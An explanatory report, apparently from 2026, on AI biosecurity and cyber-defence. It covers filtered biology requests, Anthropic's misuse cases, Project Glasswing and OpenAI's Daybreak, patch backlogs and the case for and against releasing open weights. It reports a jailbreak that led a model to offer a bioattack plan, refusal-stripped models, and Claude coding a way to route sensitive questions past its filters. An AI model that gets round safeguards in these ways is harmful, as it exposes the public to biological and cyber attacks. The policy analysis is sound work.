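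Anthropic has relaxed some of its filters because they blocked too much legitimate work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the company cut biology blocks on its main public model by about 85% in August, while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology. Fable 5.2, released in November, blocks about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The model still blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to the older Opus 5. Organisations can apply for fuller access through a verification programme for life scientists. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

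### The scientists who used Claude

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* described five cases in which people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic believed it was the first private company to publish such evidence. The users were working scientists, and the company did not claim they meant harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries.

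| Case | What happened | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Mosquito-borne virus | A platform serving dozens of researchers sent a grant application for work that could make the virus more dangerous, planned at a military institute | Blocked the request, which started the investigation |
| Bird flu | A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning work on how the virus adapts to mammals | Kept the researcher on Anthropic's weakest models |
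| Relatives of smallpox | A customer of a reseller had Opus 5 draft a whole grant application in about an hour | Allowed it, because the work aimed to weaken a virus |
| Venoms and toxins (two cases) | Researchers in state-supported programmes designed new molecules, mostly with medical aims | Let most of it through by design |

Anthropic thinks Claude gave limited help in the bird flu case, mainly with data analysis and planning. None of the cases involved the more capable Fable or Mythos models. The company separately reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It concluded that scientists with ties to such states regularly evade its access rules, but did not present the cases as evidence of an imminent attack.

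These are trained people with laboratories, so the novice trial is weak evidence about them. The toxin cases also show the limits of filters, because the same request can help someone develop a painkiller or a poison. Anthropic uses filters to keep novices from making known weapons, and it now thinks it can safely offer its most advanced biological abilities only to users it has vetted.

Bans had limited success. The operator of the platform in the first case returned within days and changed the service to send sensitive questions to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change because the operator described it as a fix for excessive refusals.

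### What publication or theft would add

If these scientists had run a published or stolen model on their own computers, Anthropic would not have learned of any of the five cases. The bird flu researcher could also have used the best available model instead of the weakest. A state programme with laboratories and experienced staff would probably gain the most from stolen weights.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models in the test, though less often than other Chinese models. Well-known jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. The test did not check whether the answers were correct. CAISI also left the model's refusals in place, so the result is a lower limit on what someone could get out of it.

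Removing refusals is common. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term for models with their refusals removed. It also reports that the security company Mindgard got past the restrictions on Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 after a week of conversation, and the model then offered to write a plan for a biological attack. The refusals failed, but the offer doesn't show that the model could write a plan that works. Filtering the training data, as *Deep Ignorance* does, is a safeguard that is harder to undo than refusals.

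### Defences and their lead times

Since nobody can send out a cure overnight, most of the protection has to exist before an attack.

| Defence | Time needed | Present state |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | Months to update software; years to bring in binding rules | Many large suppliers screen, often voluntarily |
| Early detection | Months to years to set up; then days to weeks per warning | Good for known diseases, limited for unknown ones |
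| Masks and other protective equipment | Months to years to build a stockpile; days to hand it out | Uneven; stocks expire |
| Cleaner indoor air | Years, building by building | Standards exist, but few buildings meet them |
| Vaccines for a new disease | 326 days for COVID-19; the target is 100 | Faster methods exist, but funding is unsteady |

Companies that make DNA to order can screen both orders and customers. The novice trial gave participants their materials, so it did not test this barrier. Large suppliers formed a consortium for voluntary screening in 2009, but screening adds costs that competitors can avoid by not screening. In 2024 the US government told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. A presidential order in May 2025 called for a revised policy within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one.

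Updating screening software is the one part of biological defence that resembles patching. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins could get past existing checks. After suppliers updated their software, it caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

Early detection matters because infections multiply. Suppose a disease starts with 100 infected people and the total doubles every five days. About 25,600 people will have caught it if doctors first notice it on day 40, compared with 1,600 if a laboratory finds it in wastewater on day 20. Clinics see only people who are ill enough to come in, and staff may mistake the first cases for flu. Most wastewater programmes, however, look only for diseases on a list. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample could reveal an unknown virus, but this costs more and few places do it routinely.

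A warning on day 20 still leaves a long wait for a vaccine. If infections kept doubling every five days, 1,600 would in theory become 1.7 billion after another 100 days. If masks, cleaner air and less contact between people stretched the doubling time to 20 days, the total would be about 51,000 after 100 days and about 150 million after 330. No real epidemic grows as steadily as this calculation assumes, but it shows why a fast vaccine and measures that slow the spread depend on each other.

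Masks and clean air work against any airborne disease, including one that nobody has identified. In March 2020, American officials estimated that a severe pandemic would require 3.5 billion high-grade masks, and the national stockpile held about 1% of that. Reusable respirators last for years and would make a stockpile easier to maintain. Ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps also protect people who don't know they are at risk. A 2023 American engineering standard specifies how much clean air a room needs during an outbreak, but building owners rarely have to follow it.

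Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine on 2 December. Half of the world's people did not have a first dose until the autumn of 2021. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, wants to cut the time from sequencing a virus to authorising a vaccine to 100 days by preparing vaccine designs and factories for whole families of viruses in advance. But in August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, although mRNA vaccines are the quickest kind to redesign.

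Mythos Preview had probably crossed Anthropic's known-weapons threshold by April 2026. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how far open-weight models lag in biology, but CAISI's general estimate of six months would put a freely available equivalent in about October. Six months is enough time to update screening software and order masks, but not to refit buildings or set up vaccine factories.

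## Giving defenders a head start

Software makers can do far more in a few months than vaccine makers can, if they know which flaws to fix. The main precaution of 2026 was to let defenders use the newest models before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic and OpenAI both did this, and Anthropic's published figures show where the work stalled.

### How Project Glasswing works

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said that only members of Project Glasswing, not the public, could use it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Members use the model to search their own code and the open-source code they rely on, and to stage practice attacks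 on their own systems. Anthropic covered much of this use with credits and gave $4 million in cash to open-source security groups.

Members also got a less restricted service than the public would have. Zvi's *Claude Mythos #2* explains that Anthropic monitored them for misuse but did not block their requests, because a defender may need a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements to get access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these organisations could affect more than 100 million people. Tech Brew reports that Anthropic loosened its confidentiality agreements with members so that they could share their findings with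 outsiders.

Members fix their own products with their own staff. Anthropic also scans more than 1,000 open-source projects that other people maintain, where handling a flaw involves more people. The model first produces a *candidate*, which is a crash or a suspected flaw. One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce it, judges how serious it is, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report. The maintainers receive the report privately. Anthropic normally publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a fix is released if that comes sooner. Some maintainers ask for the raw findings, which the outside firms don't check.

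### Found, confirmed, fixed and installed

Anthropic's update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing*, reports that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. That count excludes vulnerabilities found in the open-source scan, and the update does not report how many had been fixed. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

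The open-source scan has a better public record. Anthropic (2026) keeps a dashboard of the scan's results. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) and *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), both by outsiders, record earlier versions of the dashboard.

| Open-source scan | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
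| **Candidates found** | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| **Confirmed by reviewers** | 1,587, counting only flaws the model rated serious | no count | 6,009 of 6,376 reviewed |
| **Reported to maintainers** | 1,596 | about 2,500 | 5,087 |
| **Fixed by maintainers** | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| **Installed by users** | unknown | unknown | unknown |

By November, maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Nobody has measured how many users installed those fixes, and Anthropic warns that a released fix may not be widely used.

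The top rows overstate the danger. Reviewers had looked at only 17% of the candidates by November. They confirmed 94% of those, but Anthropic counts a flaw as confirmed even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainers don't plan to fix it. The model also overrates severity. Garrity found that, among findings rated by both Claude and maintainers by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

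Garrity's later post for his employer, the security company VulnCheck, is harsher. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes rather than 629, and only 15 new ones since September. Those numbers come from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of its findings, and are probably too low because Anthropic reveals an entry's details only when its disclosure period ends, which can be weeks after the fix. Garrity himself has traced 442 officially numbered vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about twice the ledger's count of fixes. On the dashboard, fixes rose by 208 over the same two months. But Anthropic has not reconciled the ledger with the dashboard, and did not answer Infosecurity Magazine's request for comment before the magazine covered the dispute.

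VulnCheck also points out that attackers have used only two of the 442 flaws, and doubts that the rest matter much. The low number is weak evidence for this, because we would also see it if the project were achieving its purpose, which is to get flaws fixed before anyone attacks them.

Bruce Schneier objects instead that Anthropic withholds the details, and in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* he calls the data "fishy". Anthropic can't reasonably publish flaws that nobody has fixed, but it does publish a *hash* of each finding, a short code computed from the full description. Once the description is public, outsiders can use the hash to check that Anthropic didn't change it. Until then, they can't judge the thousands of findings that remain secret.

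### Daybreak and Patch the Planet

OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, admits more people but gives most of them more limited access. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI's answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* describes it as more open than Anthropic's arrangement, though still carefully controlled. VPN Central's *OpenAI Daybreak Aims to Find, Fix, and Verify Software Vulnerabilities Faster* describes the three levels Daybreak had at launch.

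| Level | Who can use it | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Anyone | Ordinary programming, with the standard safeguards |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Verified defenders | Reviewing code, analysing malicious software, checking reported flaws and testing fixes |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A small group of specialists | Practice attacks that the owner of the system has authorised |

To get past the first level, users must show that they do defensive work. OpenAI lists identity checks among its safeguards and also limits the kind of work a user may do. The first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly more permissive than ordinary GPT-5.5. The full version is also more capable. TestingCatalog reports that it scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, a test of exploit writing, compared with 25.95% for ordinary GPT-5.5. Security companies can build the second level into their own products, so their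 customers can benefit without running a security team or passing OpenAI's checks.

Patch the Planet, which OpenAI founded with the security firm Trail of Bits, helps fix flaws in open-source software. More than 30 projects have joined, including curl, Go and Python, ITPro reports. Projects get free use of OpenAI's tools. Trail of Bits engineers check each finding, remove duplicates, reassess its severity and write a fix before the maintainers see the final work. This is more promising than sending maintainers a list of flaws, but outsiders can't yet tell how well it works. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Focus on Software Remediation* notes that many of the findings are still confidential.

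### A head start of 143 days

The adaptation buffer for exploit writing began, at the latest, with the announcement on 7 April. It ended when anyone could download a comparable model, which was about 28 August, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights after a two-week delay. Counted from the announcement, the buffer lasted about 143 days. By 29 September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic were describing the head start as over.

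Few defenders had the full buffer. Some launch partners had longer because they had used the model for several weeks before the announcement. The 150 organisations that joined in June had at most 87 days. Everybody else had to rely on weaker models or wait for others to send them fixes. GLM-5.3 was much weaker at whole attacks on networks, so the buffer for those lasted beyond August.

On 2 June Anthropic was still forecasting that many other companies would have such models in six to twelve months. One company released GLM-5.3 openly in under three months. A single open release is enough to end defenders' head start, even though it doesn't refute a forecast about many companies. Defenders who planned on having six months would have been three months late.

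The 143 days also had to cover the slow work of finding, checking and reporting flaws, and the time maintainers needed to fix them. A maintainer who received a report after 30 May still had part of the usual 90 days left when the weights came out. To give maintainers the full 90 days, Anthropic had to report a flaw within the first 53 days.

Some important repairs arrived in time. Besides Mozilla's 271 Firefox fixes, maintainers repaired a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website. But in early September, Garrity counted about 2,100 reported flaws with no recorded fix. The PHP weakness is the best-known flaw that stayed open. Two teams had reported it by 11 August, with 17 days of the buffer left, but the fix came out 54 days after GLM-5.3's weights.

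### Why fixing is slower than finding

A serious flaw takes two weeks to fix on average, according to Anthropic, so most individual fixes would take well under five months. But between 22 May and 2 November, maintainers were told of about 21 flaws a day and fixed about three. At that pace, fixing the 4,458 flaws that remained would take nearly four years, even if no more were reported. The true backlog is smaller, because some reports are wrong and Anthropic misses some fixes, but it is growing.

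Part of the queue is at Anthropic. Reviewers had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 of the reports sent to maintainers had gone through that review. Many of the other confirmed findings are duplicates or not worth fixing, but Anthropic says it also holds many confirmed flaws that it hasn't had the capacity to report. Keeping such a list is dangerous because a thief who copied it would not need a model to find the flaws. Other people may also find them first. Garrity identified 18 that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic told them.

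On 8 October Anthropic launched a service that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. By then it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Anthropic later lowered its totals after discovering that many reports duplicated its other reports (*About this dashboard*, Anthropic, 2026).

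This speeds up reporting by moving the checking to the people with the least time for it, and some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had assessed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor, and nine still awaited a decision. Curl is an unusually hard case because AI tools had already checked it so many times. A less carefully checked project would probably get more useful reports, but it may also have fewer people to read them.

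Many of these people are volunteers. Vlad Korsunsky of the security company Tenable told Higgins, in *Open-source maintainers have thankless—but essential—jobs*, that a project often begins as one person's solution to their own problem, and nobody plans for it to become critical to other people's businesses. AI companies have mostly offered these projects free use of models. Glasswing began with up to $100 million in credits and $4 million in cash, and Anthropic's new fund for open-source security, announced in August, consists of another $35 million in credits. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) observes that credits help projects that already have people to use them. OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) asks policymakers for sustained investment instead of money for one round of fixes.

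### Automated repair

Models that can write exploits can also write fixes. Companies that used Anthropic's code-scanning product fixed more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, with a model weaker than Mythos Preview. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers had fixed from Anthropic's scan by November. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to the companies working on their own code, which they can change without anyone else's agreement. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic doesn't say how serious the companies' flaws were, but it suggests that writing the fix is no longer the slowest step.

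Independent evidence also comes from a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which automated systems searched real open-source programs for flaws that the organisers had planted. In the final, the systems found 54 of these flaws and fixed 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and wrote fixes for 11. The systems used models from well before Mythos Preview, so current ones should do better.

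A fix that passes its tests may still leave another way to trigger the flaw, or break something the tests don't cover. Anthropic therefore requires a person to approve every fix its scanner suggests. This is sensible, but it limits how much automation can speed up patching. If a maintainer spends four hours writing each fix and two hours reviewing and releasing it, even a model that writes fixes instantly would make them only three times as fast.

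Large firms can avoid some of the delay by repairing the old versions that customers still run. Lightwell, a programme run by IBM and Red Hat, had fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java code by October, four months after it started. Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* reports that the programme has $5 billion and 20,000 engineers behind it. Customers can install these fixes without moving to a newer version, which removes a common reason for delay. But Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the companies have not named the affected code and anyone outside the programme must wait for the public fix. If an attacker obtains a customer's copy first, the private fix opens a patch gap for everyone else.

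### Software with fewer flaws to find

Software developers can also shorten the queue by no longer introducing certain kinds of flaw. Many serious flaws are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes data outside the memory set aside for it, or uses memory it has already released. About two-thirds of the 95 numbered vulnerabilities in Anthropic's November list are memory errors. The list probably overstates their share, because a memory error often causes a crash, which a model can easily confirm.

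Rust and similar languages prevent most of these errors. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24%. Its programmers had mostly left the old code alone and written new code in safer languages. This is good evidence that a complete rewrite isn't necessary, but the change took five years, far longer than the 143 days of 2026. Models could now translate old code much faster, though someone has to check that the new program behaves like the old one. A safer language would not have prevented wolfSSL's certificate flaw, which was a logic error.

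Mathematical proof can rule out mistakes in logic as well. Programmers write a precise *specification* of what the program should do, then prove that the code always does it. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system core, completed such a proof in 2009. The code had about 8,700 lines, and the proof took around 20 person-years. At the same rate, a program of 30 million lines, smaller than the Linux kernel, would take about 70,000 person-years.

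AI could greatly reduce the work of proving that software meets its specification, because a simple program can check a finished proof and nobody has to trust whoever wrote it. This makes proofs better suited to AI than ordinary fixes are. But people still have to write the specification, and a proof doesn't cover dangers that the specification leaves out, such as a fault in the processor. For the next few years, proof looks practical for small, critical parts such as encryption code, but much less so for a whole browser or hospital system.

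### Who gets the head start

All eleven launch partners of Project Glasswing are American organisations, and most are very large companies. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai criticised this kind of arrangement when it launched GLM-5.3, arguing that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, instead of a few closed providers controlling them. Alongside its scans of open-source projects, Z.ai promised model access for defensive work.

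With only 50 places, it made sense for Anthropic to start with products like Windows and Amazon's cloud, where a fix protects huge numbers of people. Anthropic and OpenAI have since widened access. OpenAI has agreements with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU institutions, according to SecurityBrief UK. But the organisations that joined later had less time, and a small supplier whose software runs in a few hundred clinics may never affect enough people to qualify.

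Private companies also decide who qualifies. They have commercial reasons to favour big customers, and an organisation they turn down has no public body to appeal to. In April there was little alternative. Zvi writes that senior American officials had been warned about such a model but kept insisting that none would appear, which left the industry to handle it. Anthropic suggests that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually be best placed to do this work.

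Wider access makes leaks more likely. If each member had an independent 1% chance per year of letting in an outsider, the chance of at least one leak would be 39% with 50 members and 87% with 200. One group did get into Mythos Preview through a vendor. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will need such tools, and it can't vet that many as carefully as the first 50. Since August it has therefore also offered narrower access, in which customers of its scanner receive Mythos 5's findings and suggested fixes but cannot give the model other instructions. This removes most of the opportunity for misuse, but it also prevents the practice attacks that many defenders want the model for.

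A head start does least for organisations that can't install fixes. A water utility with one technician gains nothing from a fix for equipment it can't update until next year. An article in Lawfare argues that governments should tighten security across the public and private sectors to prepare for a time when everyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. For the utility, that means measures that work even while a flaw remains unfixed, such as a second login step, safer default settings and detailed records of network activity. Anthropic gives much the same advice and admits that none of it is new.

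## Whether to restrict the release and export of capable models

Defenders lost their head start in August 2026 because Z.ai published GLM-5.3. The head start would have lasted longer only if someone had stopped or delayed the release. Developers have usually decided alone whether and when to release their models, but in 2026 the American and Chinese governments began to intervene.

### The choices before a release

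A developer with a capable new model has roughly four choices.

| Choice | Example | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights at once | DeepSeek-R1 | Everyone can use and study the model immediately | Nobody can undo a mistake |
| Publish in stages | GLM-5.3 | Time for testing and repairs | The protection ends when the weights come out |
| Publish a weakened version | Tencent's Hy4 | Most ordinary uses survive | Others may train the missing ability back in |
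| Withhold the weights | Claude Mythos Preview | The developer can monitor users and withdraw access | Many defenders go without, and a rival may publish anyway |

A staged release can take months or days. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019 and published its largest version 264 days later (Commey 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*). Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026 and published its weights 11 days later. Also, not everyone who can download a model can run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, which is far beyond a small hospital's means.

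### Marginal risk

A model that helps attackers may do little extra harm if they already have tools that work as well. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed judging open-weight models by their *marginal risk*, the risk they add beyond that of existing tools.

Whether to restrict a model depends on what it is compared with. In an invented example, a gang succeeds in 3 of 100 attacks with a search engine, 10 with the best published model and 12 with a new one. The new model adds nine successes compared with the search engine but only two compared with the best published model. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, warns that such results can mislead because testers often struggle to agree on a baseline.

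GLM-5.3 seems to have added little compared with Mythos Preview, but most attackers had no access to Mythos Preview. They could already download GLM-5.2, and GLM-5.3 was much better than that model at writing exploits. The comparison with GLM-5.2 is therefore the better guide to what attackers gained.

OpenAI used this kind of reasoning for its gpt-oss models in 2025. According to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, the company concluded that the models would not be substantially more dangerous than those already available. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable tests. Each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next, so small increases in risk can compound. If ten releases in a row each made attackers 10% more successful, the total increase would be about 160% (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6).

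*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers review the cumulative trend across releases as well as each release.

### The case for publishing

The best-known recent defence of open weights is Microsoft's letter of 24 July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. The letter argues that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect, rehearse and respond to attacks.

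Hugging Face's experience that month supports this. Its staff had to reconstruct the break-in from more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. After commercial models refused to help, they used GLM-5.2, a downloaded model they could run without a provider's permission.

However, the case is better evidence for giving defenders private copies than for releasing weights publicly. Commey suggests that a developer could give an emergency team a vetted model to run on its own machines, or switch off some restrictions for identified responders during an attack. Hugging Face could probably get such an arrangement, but a volunteer who maintains one small program probably could not. Publishing the weights helps that volunteer without needing anyone's approval.

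Publishing a model's weights also lets outsiders check the developer's claims. Some research into how models work internally requires the weights. Japan's AI Safety Institute, Irregular and Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 within about three months of its release, and Epoch AI's work led Mozilla to fix a Firefox flaw. Few outsiders could test Mythos Preview, which is one reason people still disagree about what it could do.

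The letter's signatories also fear that closed models leave too much power with a few providers, whose failures would affect everyone at once. In June 2026 a government order led Anthropic to switch off its newest models for every customer, which nobody could have done to downloaded models.

Many signatories have a commercial interest in openness. Nvidia sells the chips that run these models, and cloud companies rent those chips out. Google and OpenAI signed but keep their strongest models closed, so they are defending the right to publish rather than promising to publish. Commey points out that private incentives can distort the choice in both directions. A company may publish a model too readily to undercut a competitor, while other people bear the harm. It may also withhold a model too readily because subscriptions earn money whether or not withholding it makes anyone safer.

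### The case for withholding

Microsoft and the other signatories acknowledge that nobody can reliably trace or reverse modified copies of a published model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sees this as a reason to be wary of publishing the most capable models at all. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) calls Anthropic the clearest public sceptic in the industry.

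A developer can't recall a model's weights after publishing them, so waiting preserves the choice of whether to publish. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of causing lasting harm worth 200 units, and each month of delay deprives the public of 10 units of benefit. If a month of testing would reveal whether the model is dangerous, waiting gives up 10 units of benefit to avoid an expected loss of 20. But waiting avoids almost none of that loss if a rival is about to publish an equally dangerous model.

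Safeguards are also a poor substitute for restricting access to a model. Tse and colleagues cite work in which retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples restored dangerous knowledge that models had been trained to forget. Users can weaken a model's refusals by accident when they adapt it. Others remove them on purpose, and Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of copies of gpt-oss altered in this way appeared after its release.

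Giving attackers and defenders the same tool may not help them equally. A better model would not have helped the many owners of PHP servers who had not installed October's fix. Zhang cites early expert polling suggesting that AI may favour attackers, at least in the short term.

The argument that releasing models helps defenders is weakest in biology, where most defences take months or years to put in place, whoever has the model. It could therefore be reasonable to release a model that is good at hacking but not one that is equally good at designing pathogens. A single model may have both abilities, though, so a developer would have to keep the dangerous biology out of its training before releasing it.

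### Who has to wait

Commey treats withholding a model as a delay and considers how it affects three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, can look for a substitute by stealing weights, distilling a closed model or using a foreign one. Defenders can also look for a substitute but may have fewer ways to get one. Opportunistic attackers have few resources and mostly depend on the model being published.

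The first two groups, sophisticated attackers and defenders, each find an adequate substitute at a random time. Their rates are λ_S and λ_D per year, so their average waits are 1/λ_S and 1/λ_D years. The chance that a group has found one by time *t* is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), where λ is that group's rate. Publication raises that chance to 100%, an increase of e^(−λ*t*). With the paper's illustrative rates of 0.95 and 0.70, the values after one year would be as follows.

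| | Sophisticated attackers | Defenders | Opportunistic attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait for a substitute | 1.05 years | 1.43 years | Very long |
| Chance of having one after a year | 61% | 50% | Near zero |
| Chance added by publication | 39% | 50% | Near 100% |

If sophisticated attackers find substitutes for the model faster than defenders do (λ_S > λ_D), and the model is equally useful to both, publication increases defenders' abilities more than those attackers'. But opportunistic attackers gain the most, and defenders may not gain more than sophisticated attackers if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence. The defenders' larger gain in the first case is therefore not enough to justify publication.

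Commey compares policies by subtracting each one's harm from its benefits, giving less weight to later years, and deducting a one-time penalty for releases that nobody can reverse. Commey ran this calculation on 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs.

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|
| Publish with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Defenders first, then publish with safeguards | 31.3% |
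| Keep access controlled | 18.3% |
| Publish with almost no safeguards | 6.8% |

Controlled access was best in 32.3% of combinations when the inputs could vary over a wider range, and in 7.7% when they could vary over a narrower one. Because these shares depend on the ranges chosen, they are not probabilities, and the direction of the effects is more informative. Control does best when opportunistic misuse is severe and sophisticated attackers are slow to find a substitute. Even removable safeguards can be worth having, because they deter people who lack the skill or patience to remove them.

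The formula for a defenders' head start is easier to apply to real events. If defenders install protection at a rate of μ per year and publication follows after τ years, the chance that they finish before sophisticated attackers find a substitute and before publication is

μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)).

The table applies this to the 143-day head start of 2026, again with λ_S at 0.95.

| Average time to install protection | Head start of 143 days | Head start of one year | Unlimited head start |
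|---|---|---|---|
| 146 days | 54% | 70% | 72% |
| One year | 27% | 44% | 51% |

For slow defenders, cutting the average installation time from a year to 146 days helps more than extending the head start from 143 days to a year. Each further month of secrecy adds less than the one before, because attackers can get a similar model in other ways.

Commey also considers a hostile state that already has an equally good model. Withholding then takes nothing away from that state but may leave defenders worse off. Publishing is the better choice if

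Δ*b* + Δ*h* − Δ*m* > ρΔ*I*,

where Δ*b* is the yearly gain in ordinary benefits, Δ*h* the harm that defenders newly prevent each year, Δ*m* the added opportunistic misuse, Δ*I* the one-time cost of an irreversible release and ρ the discount rate. With gains of 2 and 3 units, added misuse of 4 and a discount rate of 0.35, publication is worthwhile if the one-time cost is below about 2.9 units.

The result changes if a rival has already published an equally good model. Opportunistic attackers and defenders can then use that model, so releasing another adds little to either misuse or defence. Withholding a model matters most when it is clearly better than every published one.

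The main weakness of Commey's model for the events of 2026 is its assumption that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. Commey acknowledges that this leaves out events that reach everybody at once. The publication of GLM-5.3 was such an event. If most substitutes come from rivals' releases, withholding gives sophisticated attackers less of an advantage over defenders than Commey's model implies. The argument for publishing is stronger if most come from theft or distillation. Nobody has measured how long either group takes to find a substitute, and the paper's figures are illustrations rather than estimates.

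### Thresholds and tiers

Tse and colleagues propose a way to decide about a particular model. The framework, from November 2026, is the joint work of Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety, and Z.ai. It weighs three sources of danger against a society's *resilience*, meaning its capacity to withstand and recover from harm:

- what the model can do after a well-resourced attacker has retrained it;
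- who might misuse it;
- where people will run it, and under what oversight.

A release is too dangerous when its combined risks exceed what society can absorb. The same weights could therefore be too dangerous to release now and acceptable a year later, after software maintainers have fixed the flaws the model can find. Developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so an open-weight model should face a stricter limit on its abilities than a closed one.

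The framework then sorts models into zones. Developers may publish green-zone models with basic precautions, release yellow-zone models only in stages or to restricted groups, and suspend the release of red-zone models. But the sorting depends on overall judgement instead of a formula, so two developers could classify the same model differently. Resilience also varies between countries, and published weights reach all of them, so a release that a rich country can absorb may overwhelm one with few security staff.

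GLM-5.3, which Tse and colleagues present as an example of staged release, is a hard case for the framework. If the model was too dangerous to publish on 14 August, two weeks of restricted access probably did not make society resilient enough by the end of the month. Z.ai also helped write the standard that others may use to judge its release.

Özcan and colleagues would leave less of this judgement to developers. Under their proposal for *tiered release*, government AI safety institutes would help set common standards, and developers could open a model only as far as they had shown was safe. Most models could remain open to everyone. Researchers could apply for approval to download more dangerous ones, much as they now apply to use medical data from the UK Biobank. Others could experiment in a *sandbox*, an isolated system that lets them work with a model without receiving its weights. Some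 future models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

Approved downloads can leak, as Meta's LLaMA did. A sandbox avoids this but gives researchers less freedom. Asking developers to demonstrate safety is also a problem. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A strict reading of the proposal could therefore block every advanced model, and a loose one could make the test a formality. But common standards would at least stop a developer from publishing, with minimal checks, the kind of model a more cautious competitor had withheld.

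### What European and Californian law requires

Neither the European Union nor California bans open weights as such. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Özcan and colleagues explain that the voluntary code accompanying the Act acknowledges that developers can hardly monitor published weights, and calls on them to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to users.

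California's SB 53 requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations to publish how they manage risks. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports estimates that the largest Chinese training runs as of October 2026 used about 2 × 10²⁵. On those estimates, the biggest Chinese open-weight models exceed the EU's threshold but fall well short of California's. A model can therefore be among the best at writing exploits and still not be covered by California's law.

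### The American order on Fable 5

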